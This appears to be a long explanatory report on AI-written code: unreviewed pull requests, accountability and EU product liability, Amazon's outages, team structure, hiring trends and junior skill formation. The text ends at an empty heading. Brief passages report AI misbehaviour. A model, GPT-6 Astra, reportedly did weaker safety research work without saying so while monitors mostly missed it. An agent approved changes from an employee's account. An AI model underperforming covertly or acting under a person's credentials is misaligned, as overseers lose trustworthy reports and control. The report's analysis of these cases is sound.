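Many more developers leave code unread without a formal system to replace reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a recorded review, compared with less than 30% of those from developers running fleets of agents. Some of the unreviewed code may be experimental, and a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

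There is little evidence on whether unread or lightly read code causes more trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written pull request than in the week after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so most of the difference probably comes from developers being busier. The study couldn't match fixes to the changes they repaired, and a week or two is too short for damage to maintainability to show.

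When AI both writes and checks code, a team also needs a way to notice if the checking gets worse. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without indicating this in its output, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. A team that ships unread code could test its checks with planted faults, as the shop tests its reviewers, and stop automatic merging if the checks start to catch a smaller share of the faults.

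## Deciding who answers for the code

Tests, AI reviewers and proofs catch some faults, but others will still reach the online shop's customers, and someone will have to answer for them. Accountability has four parts, which can belong to different people: the authority to approve a change, the ability to explain it, the duty to repair it, and legal or financial liability for the harm it causes.

Suppose an agent's change to the refund page also alters the orders database. On Saturday morning the checkout fails, and the shop can't take orders for six hours.

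| Part of accountability | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Authority to approve | The senior engineer who approved the change on Thursday |
| Ability to explain | The developer who instructed the agent and is now on holiday |
| Duty to repair | The engineer on call that weekend, who has never seen the refund code |
| Liability | The company, which loses the sales and repays customers it charged twice |

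The engineer on call can end the outage by restoring the previous version, without knowing why the new one failed. But if the change also overwrote customers' addresses, restoring the code won't bring them back, and the engineer needs the developer to explain which addresses are wrong. The senior engineer who approved the change could have prevented the outage, but nobody contacts them over the weekend, and an approver who bears none of the consequences has less reason to look closely next time.

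### Why a model can't answer for its work

The usual argument for keeping people accountable is that a model has no money to compensate a customer, and that the threat of a fine or dismissal can't make it more careful. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

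In *The Final Bottleneck*, the open-source developer Ronacher (2026) says that machines without sentience will never be able to carry responsibility. If so, people need to be able to understand what the machines produce. Review therefore can't really be automated, although a machine should examine the code before a person does. Ronacher concludes that developers are the bottleneck for as long as they remain accountable, and that they were already the bottleneck before AI.

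The weak step in the argument is the inference that whoever is responsible for the code must understand it. A delivery company is responsible for its driver's accident even though no manager was in the van. The argument shows that someone other than the model has to pay for the damage and fix the problem, but not that this person must have read the code.

Ronacher also considers whether accountability for software could move up from the developer to the company, but doesn't see how that would happen. In the textile mills of the industrial revolution, responsibility for a bad piece of cloth moved from the individual weaver to the factory, which simply replaced it. The comparison works best for faults that are as easy to fix as bad cloth. The shop can replace a broken refund page in an hour, but it can't take back a customer's address after revealing it to a thief.

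### When nobody can trace a decision

Kohl and Carro's warning about accountability collapse is mainly about the ability to explain how software came about. In their example of the firm that loses $50 million, the team can rebuild the version of the risk software that failed. But it can't find out how that version came about, because the AI's later weekly rewrites have overwritten the prompts, the design constraints and people's decisions to overrule the AI.

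They propose keeping a log of intentions alongside the code, reviewing the design before and after each regeneration, and appointing "regeneration auditors" to trace decisions from one version to the next. Keeping the log need not take much work, because a repository already stores every version of the code and can store prompts and specifications the same way. A firm could therefore prevent much of the collapse by changing what it saves. But a log can still be misleading if it names people who didn't make the decisions, as happened at Bashi AI when an agent approved some changes by itself from Manji's account.

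Even a complete collapse would not change who is liable. The imagined firm loses the $50 million whether or not it can explain the loss, but another loss will be harder to prevent if it can't.

### Putting a price on the risk

Companies already answer for many things nobody has inspected, and they manage this by pricing the risk. Suppose one in 500 unread changes to the shop's page layout causes a fault that costs £5,000. The expected cost is £10 per change, so a £60 review wouldn't be worthwhile even if it caught every fault. Now suppose one in 100 unread changes to payments causes a fault that costs £50,000. The expected cost is then £500 per change, and a £60 review that catches half of these faults prevents an expected £250 of losses.

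The shop can also pass the remaining risk to someone else. Insurance replaces an occasional large loss with a regular premium, and a contract can assign the loss to the other party. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. Neither arrangement requires anyone to read code. But a contract like JPMorgan's doesn't make the loss less likely unless the client can check the agent's work or refuse to use it.

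Insurers have to estimate how often faults will occur and whether many will occur at once. A flaw in a popular coding model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week, whereas shops usually burn down one at a time. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The existence of these exclusions doesn't show how many policies contain them.

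Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends checking existing insurance policies for exclusions and for cover against lost data. An insurer that offers cover could also require tests or human approval for risky changes. Insuring the risk would then still leave the firm needing to verify its code, and the insurer would help decide how much verification it does.

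### What Amazon required after its outages

Some firms have responded to outages by restricting who may approve changes. Amazon is the best-known example, but it disputes much of what the press reported.

The dispute began with a December 2025 interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. A senior employee told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Stack, that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon blamed user error, specifically badly configured access controls, and said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

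Several outages hit Amazon's retail website in early March 2026. Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders on March 2 and another 6.3 million on March 5 (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). Citing an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

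Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting.

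Other internal documents describe a broader measure. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, about 335 critical retail systems went through a 90-day "code safety reset", with additional approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because a rule for every change to a critical system covers AI-assisted changes without singling them out. The reports are good evidence that Amazon temporarily tightened its controls, but they don't establish that it permanently required senior sign-off for AI-assisted work. At least one other company does have such a rule, according to an employee whom Chen and Stratton interviewed.

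The newsletter Last Week in AWS objects that mandatory reviews need the people Amazon has been laying off. Roytburg counts roughly 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. But most of the October cuts affected middle managers, so the totals don't show how many qualified reviewers Amazon lost.

Not every AI company requires human approval for its own code. In February 2026, OpenAI described a team that had built an internal product entirely with agents. Team members may review pull requests, but they don't have to.

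### Rules in open-source projects

An open-source project may receive code from strangers, with no employer to answer for them, so many projects ask for a person's name on every contribution. Contributors to Linux sign a statement that they have the right to submit their code. The project's documentation forbids AI agents from signing it and makes the human contributor responsible for reviewing what the AI wrote.

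Other projects have refused AI-generated code altogether. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned it in 2024. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that simulates computers, did the same in 2025 because they doubted contributors could certify the legal origin of such code. That objection would apply even to a flawless program, so better models or more careful review wouldn't resolve it.

Ronacher describes a rule that addresses the workload instead. The project behind Pi, an open-source coding agent, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't trust and sometimes stops taking contributions for a while. OpenClaw, also open source, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. Pi's rule keeps the queue short, but it also turns away good work from newcomers, who then have fewer ways to earn trust.

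### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its developer as a manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said after December 9, but a May 2026 correction changed the date.

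Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by defects in their products even if nobody was careless. An injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This kind of liability therefore doesn't depend on whether a person, an agent or nobody reviewed the code. Review helps the manufacturer only if it prevents defects or helps defend against a claim.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. But the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at that time, so a company can't escape liability by showing that none of its own staff understood the code.

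The rules apply to very small firms too. Januschewsky (2026), who is about to start testing an app built with Claude Code, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Directive matters more to small software makers than the EU's AI Act does. Someone who sells an app is its manufacturer even if an agent wrote every line. The Directive doesn't specify whether the company behind the agent shares the liability.

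Only some kinds of harm count:

| Harm from defective software | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A heater's app makes it overheat and burns the owner | Yes |
| An update deletes a customer's family photos | Yes, but there may be no loss to compensate if the customer has a free backup |
| An update deletes a bakery's accounts | No, because the data are for professional use |
| The shop refunds £40 instead of £45 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
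| The shop reveals a customer's address | Not by itself, but data protection law may apply |

Most faults at the shop would therefore fall under contract, consumer or data protection law instead. Kohl and Carro's imagined $50 million loss wouldn't be covered either.

The Directive also gives companies a reason to remain able to explain their software. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the company has to disclose its relevant evidence, which the European Union notes can include documents compiled specially for the court. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company may rebut either presumption, and records of specifications, tests and proofs would help it do so. Claims are possible for ten years,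 or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, but Claude Code deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days.

A company also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by missing security updates, for as long as it controls the software.

Contracts can't remove a company's liability to the injured person, but they can determine which company finally pays. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to reclaim damages from a small software firm whose component it uses. Volunteers who publish free software outside commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product can be liable for defects in that code. If the shop's agent adds a free library to the app, the shop takes on that risk, perhaps without anyone noticing.

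The Directive takes effect through national laws, and several countries are late in passing them. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law covers apps and AI systems from December 9. Januschewsky wrote on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Sweden's proposed starting date is January 1, 2027, according to the parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Because a directive binds governments rather than companies, an injured person generally can't rely on it against a company until national law is in force.

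European lawmakers are split over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### Security law and the United States

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for handling security faults before anyone sues. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, and most of its other requirements are due to apply from December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming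 available.

These deadlines are hard to meet if nobody at the company knows the code well enough to judge what the weakness affects. Manufacturers that break the Act's rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm BCLP. The Act exempts people who contribute code to open-source products they aren't responsible for (European Union, 2024).

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and whether software counts as a product has long been unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but this was an early ruling in a single case. Courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so for most business software, liability depends largely on the contract, which often limits what the seller has to pay.

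### Whether accountability itself limits output

threedots.tech argues that what matters is how much code a team can take accountability for, rather than how much it can generate. Accountability could limit output directly, because only a few people may approve changes, or indirectly, because those people demand a lot of checking.

Suppose only one engineer at the shop may approve changes to payments and has six hours a day to do so. Each change needs an hour of checking, so an engineer who does all of it can approve six changes a day. If colleagues and automated tools do 50 minutes of the checking, the engineer needs only ten minutes per change and can approve 36 a day. The engineer is just as accountable as before, so the original limit was the time spent on checking. Beyond 36 changes a day, faster tests would no longer help. Accountability would then be the bottleneck, and the shop would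 need a second approver or quicker decisions.

The amount of checking varies widely among people and companies that are fully accountable for their code. Kun Chen answers for pull requests that go largely unread, and Meta is accountable for the changes its RADAR system merges without human review. The Product Liability Directive makes some faults more expensive but doesn't set how many people must approve a change. This suggests that accountability usually limits output by determining how much verification a firm demands.

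Approval rules can still limit output on their own. Amazon could test this by comparing the 335 critical systems covered by its reset with similar systems that kept the old rules. If the critical systems received fewer changes than the others but had just as many outages, the additional approvals would have reduced output without making the website more reliable.

### Signing without being able to refuse

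A named approver reduces risk only if that person can refuse a change. Refusing requires time to examine the change, the knowledge to recognise what is wrong with it, and a manager who will accept the delay. Suppose six junior developers each submit ten AI-assisted changes a day, and the senior engineer who approves them can spare two hours. That leaves two minutes per change, and approving one with a click is easier than finding a fault and explaining it.

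Ronacher imagines that this could lead to customers' complaints going straight to machines that write fixes, other machines reviewing the fixes overnight, and people rubber-stamping them in the morning. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in such a position a "moral crumple zone". This person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the approver wouldn't reduce the company's liability to an injured customer under the Directive, but it could distract managers from the rule that left the approver two minutes per change.

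A firm can look for this problem by counting refusals. If one change in 20 arrives with a serious fault, the chance that 100 in a row have none is about 0.6%, so an engineer who has approved 100 changes without sending any back has almost certainly let a serious fault through. The firm should also count changes that authors corrected after a comment or conversation, because a good reviewer may rarely need to refuse formally.

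More time doesn't help an approver who lacks the relevant knowledge. In the Amazon incident that involved an AI tool, the tool's advice could already affect the retail website only if a person acted on it. A second approver would have helped only if they had known the wiki was out of date.

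## Reorganising teams, jobs and training

A firm that needs approvers who can recognise a bad change can move people from other jobs, hire them or train them.

Suppose the online shop has 12 developers in two teams of six, and agents let four people write as much code as six used to. The shop could cut each team to four and save four salaries. It could instead keep all 12 developers and have the other four form a third coding team or do different work, such as specifying and reviewing.

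Mert Demirer, who co-wrote the GitHub study, considers smaller teams an obvious first step because they have fewer coordination problems (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*). A firm can then retrain some developers, or hire new people, to merge, release and maintain software. Or it can keep all its developers and run more teams. The study didn't compare teams of different sizes, so this advice is an inference.

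A third team makes sense if the shop has more worthwhile projects than it can staff. Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* (2026) reports that about 27% of AI-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, including some "nice-to-have" tools. Extra projects may therefore be worth less than the ones a firm already does. If all three teams would have to wait for the same engineer to approve changes to payments, the shop would gain more from training a second approver than from adding a team.

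### Agoda's case for small teams

Leonardo Stern, the Agoda engineer, gives a different reason for small teams. In InfoQ's account, he says Agoda's projects sped up only modestly because specification and verification need human judgment. At the shop, a developer who finishes the refund form by noon still has to wait for someone to choose between £45 and £40.

Stern argues that if the most valuable work is agreeing on a specification, then communication is the work itself, and small teams do it better. Companies used to favour small teams partly because they saw coding as the valuable work and communication as a cost. Five people can agree on intentions and unusual cases in a way that fifteen usually can't, because five people form only 10 pairs who might misunderstand each other, while fifteen form 105. But splitting fifteen people into three teams helps only if the teams can work separately.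 If the refund team changes a price rule that the checkout team relies on, the two teams still have to talk.

Stern also distinguishes three ways of treating code that an agent has written:

- **White box:** people read every line. This can't keep up with agents that produce thousands of lines an hour.
- **Black box:** the team ships what the agent produces with hardly any checking. This is fast, but too fragile for a system with many users.
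- **Grey box:** people write a specification precise enough for the agent to follow, then judge the result by evidence instead of reading the code line by line.

Stern prefers the grey-box approach, in which the engineer's main product becomes a specification that sets out testable acceptance criteria, unusual cases and design decisions. The engineer who directs the agent and approves the change remains fully responsible for it.

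For the refund page, the engineer would write down the £45 rule and check the test results and a few trial refunds, without reading the code. This works best where failures are easy to see. It wouldn't reveal that the agent had written a second copy of the discount calculation, because both copies give the right answer until somebody changes one.

Agoda sells travel rather than coding tools, so it has less reason than many companies to exaggerate. But InfoQ's account contains no measurements from Agoda's own teams. It cites older Faros data on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks, merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% longer on reviews. The longer reviews fit Stern's explanation, but 21% more completed tasks is a substantial gain. Agoda's technology chief, Zalzberg, told FutureCIO (2026) that AI was most mature in coding and less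 mature in review and monitoring, but expects it to improve in those two areas.

### Specialists, generalists and product managers

Andrew Ng, who founded the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, wants individuals to cover several jobs. In *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, Ng writes that when teams can build quickly, they spend a larger share of their time deciding what to build. Some have hired more product managers to make those decisions, moving from about eight engineers per product manager to as few as one. But conversation between engineers and product managers then slows these teams down. The fastest teams Ng sees have engineers who understand users and make the product decisions themselves.

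Anthropic also expects engineers to do a wider range of work, mainly by directing agents. They choose the design, divide up the work and judge the results, while AI fills gaps in their knowledge of databases or web pages. At the shop, Ng's engineer would phone customers about refunds, while Anthropic's would supervise agents working on refunds, checkout and stock at the same time. Anthropic's developers use AI in roughly 60% of their work but say they can fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their tasks, so directing agents still takes a lot of attention.

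Both sources have a commercial interest. DeepLearning.AI sells courses to people who want to broaden their skills, and Ng's letter relies on personal observation. Anthropic sells the agents, and many of its examples are customer success stories. It also predicts that engineers will learn an unfamiliar codebase in hours instead of weeks, so firms can move them between projects at short notice. This looks harder for reviewers than for the people writing code, because Chen and Stratton found that most reviewers already know the code.

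AI seems to encourage people to attempt more. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. Victor reports in *At LinkedIn, the Line Between Engineer and Designer Is Blurring* that managers there encourage engineers to use AI for design work. Neither source measures the quality of the unfamiliar work. Choudhuri warns that AI's ability to supply a skill can outpace its ability to judge its own work reliably, which is a particular problem for people who can't judge it either.

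Specialists are therefore most useful where mistakes are hard to notice. A generalist may not know which refund records the tax office requires. An engineer who decides what to build, builds it and approves it has no colleague to notice a misunderstanding. Ng's arrangement suits a new product with few users better than it suits a payment system.

Some delays arise outside engineering. Ng's teams have finished features before the marketing staff could work out how to explain them. At Anthropic, the legal team used Claude to cut its review of marketing material from two or three days to 24 hours. Where legal review is the bottleneck, giving lawyers a tool could help more than hiring another engineer.

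### Dedicated or shared review

A firm can also make review the main job of a few people or share it among all developers. Dedicated reviewers can respond quickly and get to know the code they check, and everyone knows who does the reviews. But careful reading is tiring. The detection rate that Entropic Thoughts cites applies only to the first hour of review each day, so eight people who each review for an hour may find more defects than one person who reviews for eight hours.

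Shared review also spreads knowledge. If three developers take turns reviewing refund changes, the shop can still fix the refund page when one of them is on holiday, and less experienced developers get practice at reading code. A firm can share ordinary reviews and still name specialists for risky areas such as payments. Chen and Stratton found that firms moved labour into review, but that doesn't show whether shared or specialist review works better.

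### Whether employers want these skills

Many practitioners think review skills have become more valuable. One practitioner quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) calls code review "by far the most important skill" and suggests testing it in job interviews. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two round-tables of researchers and practitioners who thought verification and validation were growing in importance. These are opinions. Job advertisements and pay are better evidence of what employers want.

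Channel Dive reports that Draup, which sells job-market data, analysed almost 3 million engineering and data job descriptions and found that debugging, systems design and distributed systems were the software skills most in demand. Debugging and design are close to the skills that review and specification require, but employers wanted both long before coding agents existed. A ranking from a single period can't show that demand has shifted.

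If firms were hiring more product managers per engineer, as in the teams Ng describes, openings for product managers should be growing faster than openings for engineers. *State of the product job market in early 2026* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports over 7,300 openings for product managers and over 67,000 for engineers in March, across more than 9,000 technology companies. That is about nine engineering openings for each product manager opening, no lower than the old ratio in Ng's example. Openings for product managers were 75% above their low in early 2023, but engineering openings had risen by 78%, according to Mind the Product's *What the data tells us about tech and PM lay offs* (2026).

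In June 2026, American technology companies still employed 28% fewer product managers than at the 2022 peak, according to Mind the Product. The data show no general move towards one product manager per engineer. Work could still be shifting towards specification, because engineers may be making more product decisions without a change of job title.

Demand for software developers has recovered somewhat. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American software postings rose by almost 15% after Claude Code appeared in February 2025, while postings overall fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

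Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in postings between May 2025 and May 2026. A separate analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that they made up a similar share, 69.3%, of all software postings in early 2026. If both figures use the same definition of "senior", senior postings grew only about as fast as the rest, so the increase doesn't show a clear move towards experience.

The longer trend does favour experience. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology postings rose by 9 percentage points. Most of that gain came from mid-level jobs, whose share fell by 7.7 points, while the entry-level share fell by just over one. Entry-level jobs were already rare, and in early 2026 they made up 4.5% of software postings. In earlier figures from Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the share of technology postings that asked for at least five years' experience rose from 37% to 42% between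 2022 and 2025, while the share that asked for two to four years fell. Much of this shift happened before coding agents were widely used.

Employers may also ask for experience simply because they can get it. In a weak market, technology companies can hire experienced workers for what they used to pay beginners (Fortune, 2026). A company that hires a senior engineer at a junior's salary may have no more reviewing to do than before.

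Pay data offer no clearer support. Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, told Fortune (2026) that AI software developers currently earn a wage premium. The Pragmatic Engineer, an industry newsletter, also reports that AI engineers earn more than other software engineers and that hiring managers struggle to find highly skilled people, typically senior engineers. But AI engineers mostly build products that use AI models, so their premium isn't extra pay for reviewing code or writing specifications.

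### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment by experience comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analysed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others.

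Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young people arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more lost or left their jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused. In a related calculation, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. That adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge taught at university. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only about 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

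Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it wouldn't show that demand had moved to review skills. The study covers many occupations, including customer service, and the result barely changed when the researchers left out computer jobs. A slump confined to technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result also doesn't depend on anything specific to software.

The exposure measure applies to whole occupations, which mix coding with specifying and checking. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) used LinkedIn job descriptions to score how central coding was to each role. Software engineers scored 47%, and quality assurance engineers, whose main task is checking, scored 22%. A fall in young software engineers' employment therefore can't show which part of the job employers no longer needed them to do.

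The pay figures don't suggest a shortage of experienced judgment either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among software developers, the youngest group's base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older colleagues after ChatGPT appeared, although the gap later narrowed. If employers were competing for experienced reviewers, we would expect older developers' pay to grow faster. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the youngest group's average.

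The strongest hint in the other direction is that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. Code review probably relies heavily on it too, but the comparison is between occupations and doesn't measure review.

### Learning to judge code without writing it

Today's experienced reviewers learned partly by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. A junior developer who once counted refund days from the wrong date and spent an afternoon finding the error will look for the same mistake in an agent's code. An Anthropic engineer describes learning what a right answer should look like: "I developed that ability by doing software engineering 'the hard way.'"

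With fewer junior jobs, fewer people could learn this way, and those who are hired may also learn less when working with agents. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* calls this the "skill pipeline problem". It argues that juniors can't just learn to write specifications instead, because writing a precise one requires a deep understanding of code.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects learning among 52 developers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they hadn't used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, about two grades, and hadn't completed the tasks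 significantly faster.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Way of using AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Let AI write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Start alone, then rely on AI more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Ask AI repeatedly to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Ask only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Ask for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
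| Let AI write the code, then ask questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who let AI write the code and then studied it scored best, which suggests that people can learn without writing every line. But the groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so the best scorers may be people who ask good questions and would learn more with any method. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much participants remembered later. Both researchers did the study at Anthropic, which sells coding agents and had no commercial reason to want this result.

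People may understand their code less well when an agent edits it directly than when an assistant answers their questions. For *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web version of noughts and crosses with unusual rules. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

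All the students then had to extend their game with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from a more complete program. Once the researchers adjusted for that, the agent users did worse. With the agent, students with weak programming knowledge had submitted first versions as good as those of stronger students. An employer who judges applicants by a finished program could therefore miss differences in their programming knowledge.

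Both experiments used models that are now old. A stronger agent would probably widen the gap in finished work, but could also explain its code better.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a ten-week experiment in which 32 students learned React, a tool for building web pages. Those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those who had qualified for elite competitions. Struggling learners may turn to AI more often, so neither correlation shows that AI caused the slower progress.

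*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the larger question is still open. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Companies' records of AI use cover many more people but don't show what they learn. A firm with rising output may therefore not notice that its juniors are failing to become reviewers.

### What firms and projects have tried

Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors in open-source projects, has already run into this problem. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) read its mentors' discussions and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. A finished contribution no longer showed what a newcomer understood, so mentors spent time on checking that could have gone to teaching. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the applicant did not know how to use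 Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. One organisation left the programme because it could not handle the work.

Some projects banned AI for certain kinds of work, but mentors found it nearly impossible to tell whether AI had written the code. Rules that required newcomers to understand their contributions worked better, because a mentor could check compliance by asking for an explanation, which also teaches the newcomer. This check can fail when it is done in writing. One mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. Another organisation began meeting applicants in person more often, which takes more of the mentors' time.

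Mentors' time may be getting scarcer in companies too. The *State of Talent Report* (2026) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that each engineering manager at the largest technology companies now oversees about 12 engineers, up from 10. These companies also hired about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, so they have fewer beginners to train but may have fewer senior engineers later.

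Some employers have set up training programmes. KRS (2026), a software company in Cape Town, offers eight graduates a six-week, in-person programme on building software with AI, which is in its second year in this form. Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University have partnered to train early-career engineers (Williams, 2026, *Microsoft and CMU Team Up To Train Early Career Software Engineers*). Neither announcement is evidence that the training produces better reviewers.

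A firm could find out by planting mistakes in pull requests, as the shop does to test its reviewers. It might ask half of its juniors, chosen at random, to write one feature a month by hand, and let the others use agents for everything. After six months, both groups would review the same pull requests without AI. If the first group found clearly more of the planted mistakes, the firm could weigh that gain against the hours spent writing features by hand. A firm with only a few juniors would have to pool its results with other firms', because one unusually good reviewer could determine the result.

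## Whether better models will remove the new bottlenecks

Training a junior developer to review code takes years, and much of that effort will be wasted if models soon make human review unnecessary. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026), who reviewed code by hand for years, expects that to happen. Many developers first dismissed AI-written code as too poor to use, then used it but insisted they would never hand over reviewing. Martin thinks they will hand over reviewing too.

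### The case for not reading the code

Martin's starting rule is never to read a line of the code. Martin doesn't claim that this is safe, but accepts the risk in order to write code so quickly. Other checks have to make up for the lack of reading. Automated rules block faults typical of AI-written code, such as duplicated functions and tests that test nothing. Several different models then review each change. One gets only the changed code, another the whole repository and a third only the specification. An agent fixes the problems they find, and the reviews run again.

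For a service that supplies live American football scores, Martin would write down what users need: the scores match the game, answers arrive within 200 milliseconds, and no passwords leak into the logs. An agent turns these needs into tests, which Martin doesn't read either. Martin then tries the finished program as a customer would. People still have to write the requirements and do this final trial, because a wrong specification can lead different models to the same wrong result.

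The argument is most persuasive as a point about costs. Human review never guaranteed a release without faults, so teams have always had to decide how much review a change was worth. AI makes both reviews and repairs cheap, so a team can tolerate some faults that it once paid people to prevent. Delegation is growing. Osmani cites GitHub figures showing that GitHub's AI reviewer has completed over 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that agents take part in more than one in five reviews on the site. But in the survey that Kerner reports, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, so many teams may be delegating review without the checks that Martin relies on.

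Cheap repairs help only if someone notices the fault before it does much harm. Suppose the online shop's refund page pays some customers twice. An engineer's repair costs £300 and an agent's costs £3. If monitoring catches the fault after £100 of losses, the agent cuts the total cost from £400 to £103. If nobody notices until the accountant closes the year's accounts and the shop has lost £50,000, the cheaper repair makes almost no difference.

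The comparison with writing code also has a gap, which Martin acknowledges. When developers stopped typing code, people still reviewed it before it reached customers. If they stop reviewing it, tests, guardrails and monitoring have to take the place of review, and AI reviewers still miss many faults. Teams would also lose a way of learning about their own software. Martin hasn't fully solved the problem of keeping requirements accurate at this speed and expects it to be the next bottleneck. Even on this forecast, people would still limit output through specification.

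### Why checking could stay scarce

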